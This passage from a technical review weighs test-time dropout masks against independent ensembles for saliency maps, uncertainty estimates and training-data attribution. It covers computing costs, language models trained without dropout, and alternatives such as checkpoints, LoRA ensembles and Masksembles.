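Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye conclude that dropout and ensembles "always pass", but their own house-price results contradict this for dropout. Their criterion for passing on CIFAR-10 was also lenient. They measured how similar the maps were before and after randomizing the weights or shuffling the labels, so a pass shows that the maps changed but not that the spread grew. With integrated gradients, the standard deviation map in their example became almost blank as the weights became random, which means the spread shrank. With shuffled labels, the standard deviation maps for integrated gradients kept a similarity of 0.89, where 1 means no change.

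Ensembles may have an advantage in the test with random weights. If each member receives its own random weights, the members will almost certainly disagree, whereas masked copies all share one set. The house-price networks also had only eight units in each hidden layer, and dropout acted only on the last layer. Still, a user would want the spread to increase when the weights carry no information, and only the ensembles' spread did so consistently. The CIFAR-10 tests did not include ensembles.

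### The 2026 evaluation framework

Schiller and colleagues scored uncertainty attributions on eight measures, using wine-quality ratings and handwritten digits. They compared test-time dropout, at rates of 10% for wine and 20% for digits, with DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units. They left out independent ensembles because of the computation required.

The table gives four of the eight measures for test-time dropout on the wine dataset. Repeatability is the rank correlation between repeated calculations on the same input. Feature flipping measures how the uncertainty changes as the researchers remove the highest-ranked features. Rank improvement measures how far a feature moves up the ranking after it is given an extreme value. For example, a move from fourth to first scores 0.75. The last column compares the attributions with a linear estimate of how dropout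 noise should spread through the explanation.

| Explanation method | Repeatability | Feature flipping (lower is better) | Rank improvement | Agreement with linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.96 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Input × gradient | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.01 | 1.22 | −0.50 | 0.04 |
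| LIME | 0.13 | 1.21 | −2.01 | 0.16 |

The first method passes the output back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the units, and the third multiplies each gradient by the input value. These two methods and integrated gradients clearly beat SHAP and LIME, which add noise because they estimate each feature's effect from random samples. SHAP did best on one other measure, stability under small changes to the input.

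DropConnect beat dropout on most measures. With integrated gradients, for example, it reduced the feature-flipping score from 1.12 to 0.89 on wine and from 0.75 to 0.50 on digits. But DropConnect acted only on the last layer, while dropout acted on every fully connected layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping weights instead of units.

The ranking is less certain for images. When Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of patches in the digit images, the altered pixels moved down the uncertainty ranking on average with every method. They suspect the measure may not suit images well. Rank improvement and agreement with the linear estimate were also almost unrelated across examples, although both should indicate whether uncertainty is assigned to the right features.

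High repeatability means that a new set of dropout masks gives nearly the same saliency map. A newly trained network could still give a very different map, so high repeatability does not show that masks can replace independent networks.

### Gaussian noise instead of masks

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) multiplies every weight in a trained network by its own random number from a normal distribution with mean 1, computes a saliency map, and averages the maps from about ten such networks. Unlike dropout, this does not require suitable layers in the network. To set the noise level, it increases the noise until the network loses 5% of its accuracy above chance, so a ten-class network with 90% accuracy would fall to 86%.

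Like NoiseGrad, dropout uses random multipliers with mean 1, applying one to each unit's output. At a 10% dropout rate, their standard deviation is 0.33, which is within the 0.2 to 0.4 range where NoiseGrad's maps looked best in one experiment. Unlike NoiseGrad, a dropout mask changes all the weights leading out of a unit together.

Bykov and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so they knew where the evidence for each class lay. They scored the saliency maps on three measures. Localisation is the share of the most important pixels that fall inside a box around the digit. Faithfulness is the correlation between the importance of a group of pixels and the effect of blacking them out. Sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly.

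| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.022 |
| Both combined | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.015 |

The maps pointed to the digit more often, which is better evidence than a cleaner picture. But SmoothGrad, which does not change the weights, achieved about nine tenths of NoiseGrad's improvement in localisation, so most of that gain does not depend on having different networks. The largest improvement was in sensitivity, which is close to a direct measure of smoothness.

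### Do masked maps match the average over independent networks?

None of these studies answers the question. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro computed both kinds of average but did not measure how close the two averages were. Bykov and colleagues compared NoiseGrad with two other ways of sampling around one trained network and found only slight differences, but the published comparisons do not include independent networks or dropout masks.

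The results support a more modest claim, that perturbing one network gives steadier maps and can improve localisation. Steadiness alone is poor evidence of agreement with other networks, since Woerl and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps still depended on the seed. Dropout masks may do better than SmoothGrad because they change the network itself. But every masked copy keeps the same trained weights, and the differences between separately trained networks were larger than the signal they shared.

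An experiment like that of Woerl and colleagues could answer this question if its networks used dropout. The average map from 29 networks would serve as the reference for the thirtieth. If masks help, the thirtieth network's map averaged over masks should be closer to the reference than its map with dropout off. Comparing this masked average with the average map from two, three or more networks left out of the reference would then show how many independent networks are needed to match it.

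## What does it cost in training, running time and memory?

Test-time dropout saves training time and storage, but every masked pass adds running time. In attribution, the extra passes can cancel the saving because each one has to process the whole training set. In prediction, 25 masked passes take about as long as running 25 independent networks once each.

### Four kinds of cost

Deng and colleagues distinguish between the time to train the networks, the time to compute attributions after training, and the number of weights to store. A fourth requirement is peak memory, the most memory the program uses at any one moment.

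Let *t*_train be the time needed to train one network. Let *t*_score be the time for one scoring run, which computes attributions from one network, either under one mask or with dropout off. For *I* networks with *D* masks each, the costs are:

| Method | Training time | Scoring time | Stored networks | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ensemble | *I* × *t*_train | *I* × *t*_score | *I* | Baseline |
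| Dropout ensemble | *I* × *t*_train | *I* × *D* × *t*_score | *I* | Same as baseline |
| Forward-only variant | *I* × *t*_train | *I* × *t*_score + *I* × (*D* − 1) × *t*_forward | *I* | Grows with *D* |

Here *t*_forward is the shorter time for a pass that reuses the network's gradients. Dropout saves training only if its masks make a smaller *I* sufficient.

Dropout masks add no weights, so one Music Transformer has 13 million weights and an ensemble of ten has 131 million, however many masks the user runs. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a program doesn't have to store the masks either, because it can redraw each one from its random seed.

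Compressed training gradients can take more storage than the weights. Anyone who wants to attribute further outputs later must keep these gradients or compute them again. With TRAK, storing 2,048 numbers for each of 5,000 examples takes about 41 MB per scoring run. That comes to 5.1 GB for five networks with 25 masks each, and 1.0 GB for 25 independent networks. The weights of all 25 MNIST networks take about 11 MB, so in that case the dropout ensemble would need more storage overall.

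### When do fewer networks save time?

Replacing 25 independent networks with five networks run under 25 masks each saves 20 training runs but raises the number of scoring runs from 25 to 125. The total time therefore falls only if a scoring run takes less than a fifth as long as a training run.

In general, replacing *J* independent networks with *I* networks under *D* masks saves time if

(*J* − *I*) × *t*_train > (*I* × *D* − *J*) × *t*_score.

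If *I* × *D* is no larger than *J*, the replacement always saves time, because it needs no extra scoring runs. The table applies the inequality to the ensemble sizes that Deng and colleagues compared.

| Independent networks | Replacement | Training runs saved | Scoring runs added | Scoring run must take less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 networks, 10 masks each | 20 | 25 | 80% of a training run |
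| 25 | 5 networks, 25 masks each | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 25 | 5 networks, 50 masks each | 20 | 225 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 network, 10 masks | 9 | 0 | No limit |
| 10 | 1 network, 25 masks | 9 | 15 | 60% |

These limits assume that both ensembles give equally good attributions. The best number of masks for a given budget also depends on how noisy each pass is.

### Why scoring is slow in attribution

An ordinary prediction takes one forward pass on one new input. Gradient-based attribution needs a separate gradient for every training example, whereas training needs only the average gradient over each batch. TRAK then compresses each gradient and inverts a matrix.

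The length of training gives a rough idea of how much computation scoring takes relative to training. In Deng and colleagues' TRAK experiments, each network trains on 2,500 examples, but one scoring run processes all 5,000. The MNIST networks train for 100 epochs, so training processes 250,000 examples and a scoring run processes 2% as many. The figure is 4% for the CIFAR-2 networks, which train for 50 epochs, and 10% for the Music Transformer, which trains for 20.

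Scoring an example usually takes longer than training on it once. Five networks with 25 masks would still save time if scoring takes up to ten times as long on MNIST, or up to five times as long on CIFAR-2. For a network that makes a single pass through its training data, one scoring run would take at least as long as training did, so adding 100 scoring runs to save 20 training runs would make the total time much longer.

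### The forward-only variant

Deng and colleagues report that the forward-only variant, which masks only the probabilities, takes about half the scoring time of the full version. Scoring with five networks and 25 masks each then takes as long as about 62 full runs instead of 125, and the break-even point rises from 20% of a training run to about 53%.

The variant needs much more memory. These are the peaks with five trained networks, in megabytes:

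| Network and data | Full version | Forward-only, 3 masks | Forward-only, 10 masks | Forward-only, 25 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 342 | 636 | 1,956 | 4,787 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-2 | 344 | 638 | 1,966 | 4,797 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-2 | 477 | 785 | 2,087 | 4,877 |
| Music Transformer, MAESTRO | 538 | 634 | 1,529 | 3,421 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the increase in memory use to terms the program stores. On MNIST, each extra mask adds about 189 MB. The formula uses only one probability per training example from each masked network. For five networks with 25 masks each, that is 625,000 numbers, or about 2.5 MB. Most of the extra memory therefore seems to come from the software rather than the method, and a program that kept a running average could probably avoid it.

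The variant also saves less time than expected. A forward run takes about a third as much arithmetic as a forward and a backward run together, so with 25 masks the variant should need at most 36% of the full scoring time. The software may do more work under each mask than the formula requires, such as the extra random projections that could also explain the variant's high LDS.

### Reusing gradients with dropout off

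With dropout off, a program can repeat TRAK's random projection without recomputing the gradients. Deng and colleagues do not report timings for this, so its effect on the break-even point is an inference.

By the earlier estimate for MNIST, five networks with 25 masks each perform about as well as ten independent networks with 25 projections each. If projecting takes almost no time, the ten networks need only about ten scoring runs. The masked ensemble then saves five training runs but adds 115 scoring runs, so it saves time overall only if a scoring run takes less than about 4% as long as a training run. If projecting takes nearly all of the scoring time, the masked ensemble is faster in both training and scoring, because it needs 125 projections and the ten networks need 250.

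The computation saved by reusing gradients depends on the network. A plain random projection multiplies each gradient entry by 2,048 numbers, while a fully connected network uses each weight in only about three multiplications per example, so projection should account for most of the arithmetic on MNIST. The Music Transformer uses the same weights at every position in a sequence, so computing its gradients takes a larger share of the work and reusing them would save more.

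### Predictions and uncertainty

Estimating uncertainty with *D* masked passes takes *D* forward runs, the same number as with *D* independent networks. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, estimates that dropout sampling multiplies the computation for a prediction by 20 to 100. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (2023), a hundredfold increase can be prohibitive for monitoring heart or brain signals. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait but does not reduce total computation.

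Dutta and colleagues measured both sides of the trade for their image-drawing networks, with 100 masks on one network against 20 independent networks.

| Dataset | Training, dropout | Training, ensemble | Time per image, dropout | Time per image, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion | 17.7 hours | 235.4 hours | 0.077 s | 0.032 s |
| Hurricane | 17.6 hours | 239.1 hours | 0.077 s | 0.031 s |
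| Asteroid impact | 17.9 hours | 164.1 hours | 0.085 s | 0.025 s |

The dropout network took 72 MB of storage and the ensemble 1,440 MB. Dropout was two to three and a half times slower per image, but this would cancel out the time saved in training only after about 9 to 18 million images. For a scientist who views a few thousand images, dropout takes far less computing time overall, although the ensemble's images were more accurate.

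The dropout network also took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long to train as the average ensemble member, although both trained for the same number of epochs. Ashukha and colleagues trained their WideResNet for longer when it used dropout, because dropout usually slows learning. One dropout network can therefore take longer to train than one ordinary network, and the formulas above don't include this difference.

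### Dropout only in the late layers

A common way to shorten masked passes is to apply dropout only near the output. The layers before the first mask then give the same result every time, so the program runs them once, stores the result and repeats only the rest. If the repeated part makes up a fraction *r* of a forward run, *D* masks take as long as

1 + (*D* − 1) × *r*

ordinary runs. With 50 masks, that is about 1.5 runs if *r* is 1% and about 11 if *r* is 20%.

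Holm, Wright and Augenstein (2022), in *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification*, used this shortcut with 50 masks on the final dropout layer. A single run with dropout off was still about ten times faster. Using the masks gave the best uncertainty estimates overall, but the plain softmax probabilities were competitive and sometimes better, even without temperature scaling. They did not test dropout throughout the network, so their results do not show how much worse the shortcut is, if at all.

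Ovadia and colleagues did make that comparison. The table gives median results over the shifted versions of each dataset, and lower is better.

| Data and measure | Single network | Last-layer dropout | Full dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.416 | 0.349 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.127 | 0.136 | 0.034 |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.754 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.043 |
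| Ad clicks, Brier score | 0.385 | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| Ad clicks, calibration error | 0.097 | 0.100 | 0.085 |

On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout achieved only about an eighth of full dropout's improvement in Brier score and none of its improvement in calibration. On ImageNet, where nobody had tuned the methods, last-layer dropout had a better Brier score than full dropout. Using more masks is unlikely to recover the improvement lost on CIFAR-10, since Ovadia and colleagues found that it had little effect on last-layer dropout.

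The best position also depends on the task. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) tested networks that classify road users and signs in cropped photographs or draw a box around them. Each network has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a small head, which turns those features into an answer. The paper compared dropout throughout the network with three versions that need less computation and leave the backbone unmasked, using 20 masks each time.

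For classification, a single dropout layer between backbone and head worked best under most kinds of shift, such as rain and fog. Dropout just before the output gave higher accuracy on unusual objects such as concrete mixers. Dropout throughout the head made classification much less robust in rain, but it matched full dropout for drawing boxes. The single layer after the backbone gave much worse uncertainty estimates for boxes.

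Full dropout was sometimes an easy baseline to match in these tests. In heavy simulated rain, it classified 69.7% of images correctly, compared with 72.9% for a single network and 77.5% for an ensemble of five. The best dropout rate for classification was 5% for full dropout but between 15% and 35% for the layer after the backbone, so anyone who moves the dropout layers should tune the rate again.

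If the early layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, dropout masks applied only after those layers will produce the same spread for both. In the depth-estimation study by Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues, dropout worked best in the encoder, the early part of the network that the late-mask shortcut would run only once.

The shortcut should save less computation in attribution. The program can reuse the early part of the forward run, but it has to repeat the whole backward run for each mask, because each mask changes the gradient that reaches the early layers. The forward-only variant needs no backward run because it uses only the probabilities under each mask. Combining it with late-layer dropout could mean that extra masks need almost no extra computation, but Deng and colleagues did not test the combination.

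## What else can stand in for independent models, and what suits large language models?

Developers train many large language models with little or no dropout. Applying dropout at test time then removes units that the network was never trained to work without. Substitutes for an ensemble that don't depend on dropout include checkpoints saved during one training run, small trainable additions to a shared base model, and attribution methods that work with a single network. Most of the evidence for them comes from small models.

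### Why language models rarely have dropout

Early language models did use dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives a rate of 10% for BERT, GPT-2 and T5. *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-3 and OPT also used it, while PaLM used it only in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a narrower dataset. Developers of LLaMA-style models stopped documenting dropout.

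A model may have used dropout even if its report doesn't mention it, but four NVIDIA reports explicitly describe models without dropout: *Nemotron-H* (2025), *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). The largest of these models has 120.6 billion parameters. They all combine several kinds of layer, but NVIDIA also used no dropout in an ordinary transformer that it trained for comparison.

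Dropout guards against overfitting, and a model that sees each piece of text only once is unlikely to overfit. Liu, Bauer and Manning tested this by training a BERT model and two Pythia models, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, at different dropout rates. The models without dropout predicted text better and scored higher on grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none.

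Models trained for several epochs on a smaller dataset may use dropout. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) trained its 130-million-parameter models for ten epochs with 10% dropout in the attention layers, and its 350-million-parameter models for one epoch without dropout. Fine-tuning often takes several epochs too, so a language model may have been trained with dropout at that stage even if its initial training used none. Anyone planning to use dropout masks should check whether either stage included dropout.

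Elhoushi and colleagues want to bring back layer dropout, a form of dropout that skips whole layers at random. With a suitable schedule, it reduced training computation by up to 25% at similar or lower loss and made the trained models more robust to missing layers. Such models might tolerate random layer masks at test time, but the paper uses this robustness to speed up text generation, not to build ensembles.

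### Switching dropout on only at inference

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) rule out the Bayesian use of dropout for many popular language models because those models don't include dropout. Adding dropout to such a model would introduce considerable noise even at a low rate. By the one-weight formula, a 1% rate gives each unit's output a standard deviation of about 10% of its normal size, and a deep network adds this noise in many layers.

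*Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference* (2026) tested 19 transformers without dropout and with a 10% dropout rate at test time. Ten were more accurate without it. The largest drop was in a RoBERTa model fine-tuned for question answering, whose accuracy fell from 73.5% to 49.7%. RoBERTa is closely related to BERT and was presumably trained with dropout, so training with dropout doesn't guarantee that dropout at test time is harmless. In the five most affected models, most of the loss was on memory tasks, while reasoning scores stayed fairly stable.

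Other studies show only that dropout masks make a model's predictions vary, which is a much weaker finding. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) applied 10% dropout at test time to GPT2-XL and OPT-2.7B, both from model families trained with it. Over three passes, all 500 test sequences showed some epistemic uncertainty, and the probability of the most likely next token (a word or part of a word) changed by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Almost any random disturbance would produce some variation. With three passes, an estimated standard deviation also has a relative error of about 50%, but the method can tolerate a rough estimate because it only compares one model's uncertainty with another's.

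*Token-Level Uncertainty-Aware Objective for Language Model Post-Training* (2025) used 100 passes with 10% dropout to estimate uncertainty for each token. It confirmed that the epistemic part of the uncertainty grows with the dropout rate and treated this as a sign that the measure works. But this also means that the size of the estimate depends on the rate the user picks, which is especially a problem when training gives no guide to the right rate.

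### Adding noise instead of masks

To detect hallucinations, meaning plausible but wrong answers, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues propose adding small random numbers to the outputs of hidden units, which requires neither dropout nor retraining. In their main example, Llama-2-7B-chat answered 1,319 school mathematics questions ten times each. For each answer, they drew one set of noise values between 0 and 0.07 and added the same set in every layer from 20 to 32, because noise drawn independently for each layer could partly cancel out. Dropout may have this problem too, since it draws a separate mask for each layer.

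They then computed the entropy of the ten final answers. The entropy is zero if all ten agree, and 0.88 bits if seven of them are "3" and the other three are "4". AUROC here measures how well the entropy separates questions whose most common answer is wrong from the rest.

| Source of variation | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random choice of words | 0.716 | 23.6% |
| Random choice of words plus noise | 0.761 | 24.1% |

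The noise improved detection without lowering accuracy. The model got about three quarters of the questions wrong, so the result may not hold for much stronger models. The result also does not show that the noise matches the variation between independently trained language models, because the experiment did not include an ensemble of them.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, need storage but no extra training, and they work without dropout. Deng and colleagues tried them with TRAK on the MNIST network. The LDS rose from 0.122 with one checkpoint to 0.170 with three and 0.188 with five. Five independent networks reached 0.275, so using five checkpoints instead of one gave about 43% of the improvement that five independent networks gave.

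Even this may overstate what checkpoints contribute. If each checkpoint gets its own random projection, as each independent network does, averaging five checkpoints also averages five projections. Repeating the projection ten times on the final network alone gave 0.210, more than five checkpoints did.

Using 25 masks on each of the five checkpoints raised the LDS to 0.373. This takes 125 masked passes, so a fair comparison would use 125 masked passes on the final network. Deng and colleagues did not run that test, but the curve fitted earlier to one network's results for 10 and 25 masks gives an estimate of its LDS.

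| Checkpoints | Masks on each | Total passes | Measured LDS | Estimate for the same passes on the final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 0.318 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.342 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 0.359 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 25 | 125 | 0.373 | 0.38 |

The measured values are all slightly below the estimates. The curve is based on two points, so this small gap means little. Still, there is no sign that the earlier checkpoints add anything beyond the extra passes. This is plausible because the checkpoints share the same starting weights, data order and half of the training data.

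Snapshot ensembles are meant to make checkpoints differ more. The method repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate during training and saves a copy of the network in each cycle. Raising the rate lets the network leave one solution, and lowering it lets the network settle in another. According to *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, snapshot ensembles still tend to do worse than independent ensembles and use as much memory.

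### LoRA ensembles

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a common way to fine-tune a large model with few new weights. It freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 512 rows and 512 columns, it has 262,144 weights. With a rank of 8, *B* is 512 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 512, so together they have 8,192. A set of such additions is called an adapter. A LoRA ensemble consists of several adapters trained on one base model.

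Deng and colleagues tested this with TRAK on the Music Transformer. They trained the base model for ten epochs on all 5,000 sequences, then trained each adapter for another ten on its own random half of the data. Each adapter changed two matrices in each of the six attention layers and added about 98,000 weights, or 0.75% of the network.

One base network with three adapters had about the same LDS as five independent networks. It took 78.4% less training time and 60.5% less scoring time, and had 79.6% fewer parameters. Scoring three members instead of five accounts for only a 40% saving, so each adapter also took about two thirds as long to score as a full network, presumably because scoring it requires gradients for far fewer weights.

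The saving in scoring time is an important advantage over dropout, where every extra mask adds another full scoring run. Extra random projections probably do not explain the LoRA ensemble's result, because it had fewer members than the ensemble it matched. But it may have benefited from a base model trained on the whole dataset, whereas Deng and colleagues describe the independent networks for TRAK as training on random halves.

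Adapters can differ in ways that dropout masks cannot, because each has its own training run, with its own data order and subset of examples. They still share everything the base model learned, so their differences cannot reflect how another base would have turned out. This matters less for questions about the fine-tuning data, since each adapter can omit different fine-tuning examples. Adapters are less likely to be enough for tracing an answer to the base model's original training text.

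LoRA ensembles look like the most natural substitute for independent models when a language model is already being fine-tuned, because they need no dropout and only one large base model. But this attribution result comes from a single music task and a network with 13 million weights, and it is not evidence about uncertainty estimates.

### Masksembles

Like dropout, Masksembles uses masks, but it chooses from a few fixed ones instead of generating a new random mask each time. The developer generates the masks before training, and training uses one, picked at random, for each example. After training, the network runs once with each mask.

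Ordinary dropout training almost never repeats a mask, so every unit has to work with every other. With four fixed masks, each masked network trains on about a quarter of the examples and can learn its own solution, at least in the units it doesn't share.

Three numbers control the masks: how many there are, *N*; how many units each leaves on, *M*; and a scale *S* that sets how much they overlap. The procedure is:

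1. Take *N* lists of *M* × *S* zeros.
2. In each list, change *M* randomly chosen zeros to ones.
3. Delete any position that is zero in every list, because no mask uses that unit.

The average overlap between two masks, measured as the units both leave on divided by the units at least one leaves on, is roughly

1 / (2*S* − 1).

In a layer of 128 units with *S* = 2, each mask leaves 64 on. Two masks share 32 units on average and use 96 between them, an overlap of one third. As *S* grows, the overlap falls towards zero and the members become separate networks. As *N* grows, training uses each mask less often, and the method turns into ordinary dropout at a rate of 1 − 1/*S*. At the 10% rate that Deng and colleagues used, *S* is 1.11 and two masks overlap by 82%, which helps explain why masked copies are so alike.

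The paper reports that Masksembles beat test-time dropout on accuracy, calibration and detecting unfamiliar images, and perform about as well as independent ensembles on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This fits Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu's earlier finding that separately trained subnetworks are almost as diverse as independent networks.

To get lower overlap with *S* = 2, the developer must either double the width of the layer or accept members with half as many units. Gillis and Trappenberg group Masksembles with snapshot ensembles and BatchEnsemble (which gives each member a small modification of shared weights) as methods whose members exist explicitly from training onwards. A developer cannot add Masksembles' masks to a finished language model without training it further.

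### Attribution from perturbed copies

DAUNCE, by Pan and colleagues, uses the differences between its perturbed copies of the model instead of averaging them out. It scores a training example by the covariance between that example's loss and the test example's loss across the copies.

Suppose the test example's loss is 1, 2, 1 and 2 in four copies of the model. If training example A has losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, its covariance with the test loss is 0.1. If example B has a loss of 0.7 in every copy, its covariance is zero. The calculation uses only losses, so it needs no gradients. Pan and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's GPT models, whose weights are not public. To their knowledge, this was the first data attribution on proprietary language models.

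DAUNCE therefore suits a model that outsiders can fine-tune but not inspect. It still needs an ensemble, because someone has to fine-tune every copy.

### Smaller and untrained networks

Making the ensemble members smaller also reduces training while keeping them independent. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* computed TRAK scores on one network and tested how well they predicted the outputs of another.

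| Network to explain | Network used for TRAK | Relative size | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Same design | 1.00 | 0.458 |
| Music Transformer, 6 layers | Music Transformer, 3 layers | 0.52 | 0.448 |
| GPT-2 | Same design | 1.00 | 0.169 |
| GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.165 |
| GPT-2 | A GPT-2 with 3.7 million weights | 0.03 | 0.104 |
| ResNet-9 | Same design | 1.00 | 0.324 |
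| ResNet-9 | ResNet-18 | 2.31 | 0.099 |

A smaller model of similar design, with half to two thirds of the weights, did almost as well as the original. Similar design mattered more than size, since ResNet-18 did badly despite being larger than the network it stood in for. For a language model, several small models of similar design, trained from different seeds, could therefore be a good alternative to dropout masks on the large model. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and these results don't show how small the substitutes can be for a model a thousand times larger.

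The same paper also ran TRAK on untrained networks with random weights, so the ensemble needed no training time. The LDS was still clearly above zero on digits and on cat and dog photographs. It rose with the number of networks, although extra random projections may account for part of the rise.

For GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, scores from the model before fine-tuning had an LDS of 0.182, compared with 0.161 after fine-tuning. Keeping the 60% of training texts with the highest scores worked about equally well whichever model produced the scores, and better than a random selection. The model's gradients before fine-tuning apparently indicate which texts would improve it, but they cannot capture anything that depends on what it learns later.

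### Explaining the one model that exists

Averaging over seeds estimates how the training data affect a typical run. The owner of a large language model usually has only one run and may want to know how the data shaped that specific model. The order of the training examples is then part of the explanation. If the owner could remove some examples and retrain with the same starting weights, the same order for the remaining examples and no hardware noise, any change in the output would come from the removal.

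Several attribution methods, such as TracIn, follow a single training run in this way. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* points out that the LDS is poorly suited to evaluating them because it uses networks retrained in other random runs. A method could describe one model accurately and still get a mediocre LDS.

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, use only the final weights. They approximate the trained network by a Gaussian process and ask how much less certain its output for a test input would be without a given group of training examples. The score is

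½ log₂(variance without the group / variance with all the data).

If removing the group raises the variance from 1 to 4, the group was worth 1 bit. The method can also account for duplicate examples because it scores whole groups.

In one test, Tailor and colleagues hid a small pattern in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images wrong labels, so they knew which examples caused the resulting mistakes. Their method ranked all of the responsible images among its top 50, while TRAK found 0.9% of them. But comparing the network's internal features found 98.5%, so the test mostly measures whether a method detects the shared pattern. TRAK was also given only one trained network, the setting where it is weakest. When the researchers removed the highest-ranked examples from ordinary CIFAR-10 data and retrained, TRAK did almost as well as their method.

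### Dropout as gradient compression

*Toward Efficient Influence Function* uses "dropout" to mean discarding entries of a gradient rather than turning off units in the network. The network runs with all its units on and produces a full gradient for each example. The method then keeps a random selection of the entries, the same for every example so that the gradients remain comparable.

This replaces TRAK's random projection, not its ensemble. It takes far less arithmetic because it only copies entries. On GPT-2, compressing all the gradients took 9.8 seconds, compared with 454 seconds for a fast form of random projection.

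The largest test used Pythia-6.9B, fine-tuned on text from six sources, and kept 128 entries of each gradient, or about one in 54 million. For 83% of the test examples, the highest-scoring training example came from the same source, compared with 17% for random choice. The result was weaker in a harder test, where removing the 40% of training examples with the highest scores and retraining raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) only from 2.54 to 2.58.

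Repeating the selection and averaging the scores should reduce the noise from compression, as repeated projections do in TRAK. It could not reduce the noise from the training seed, because every repetition would use the same weights and gradients.
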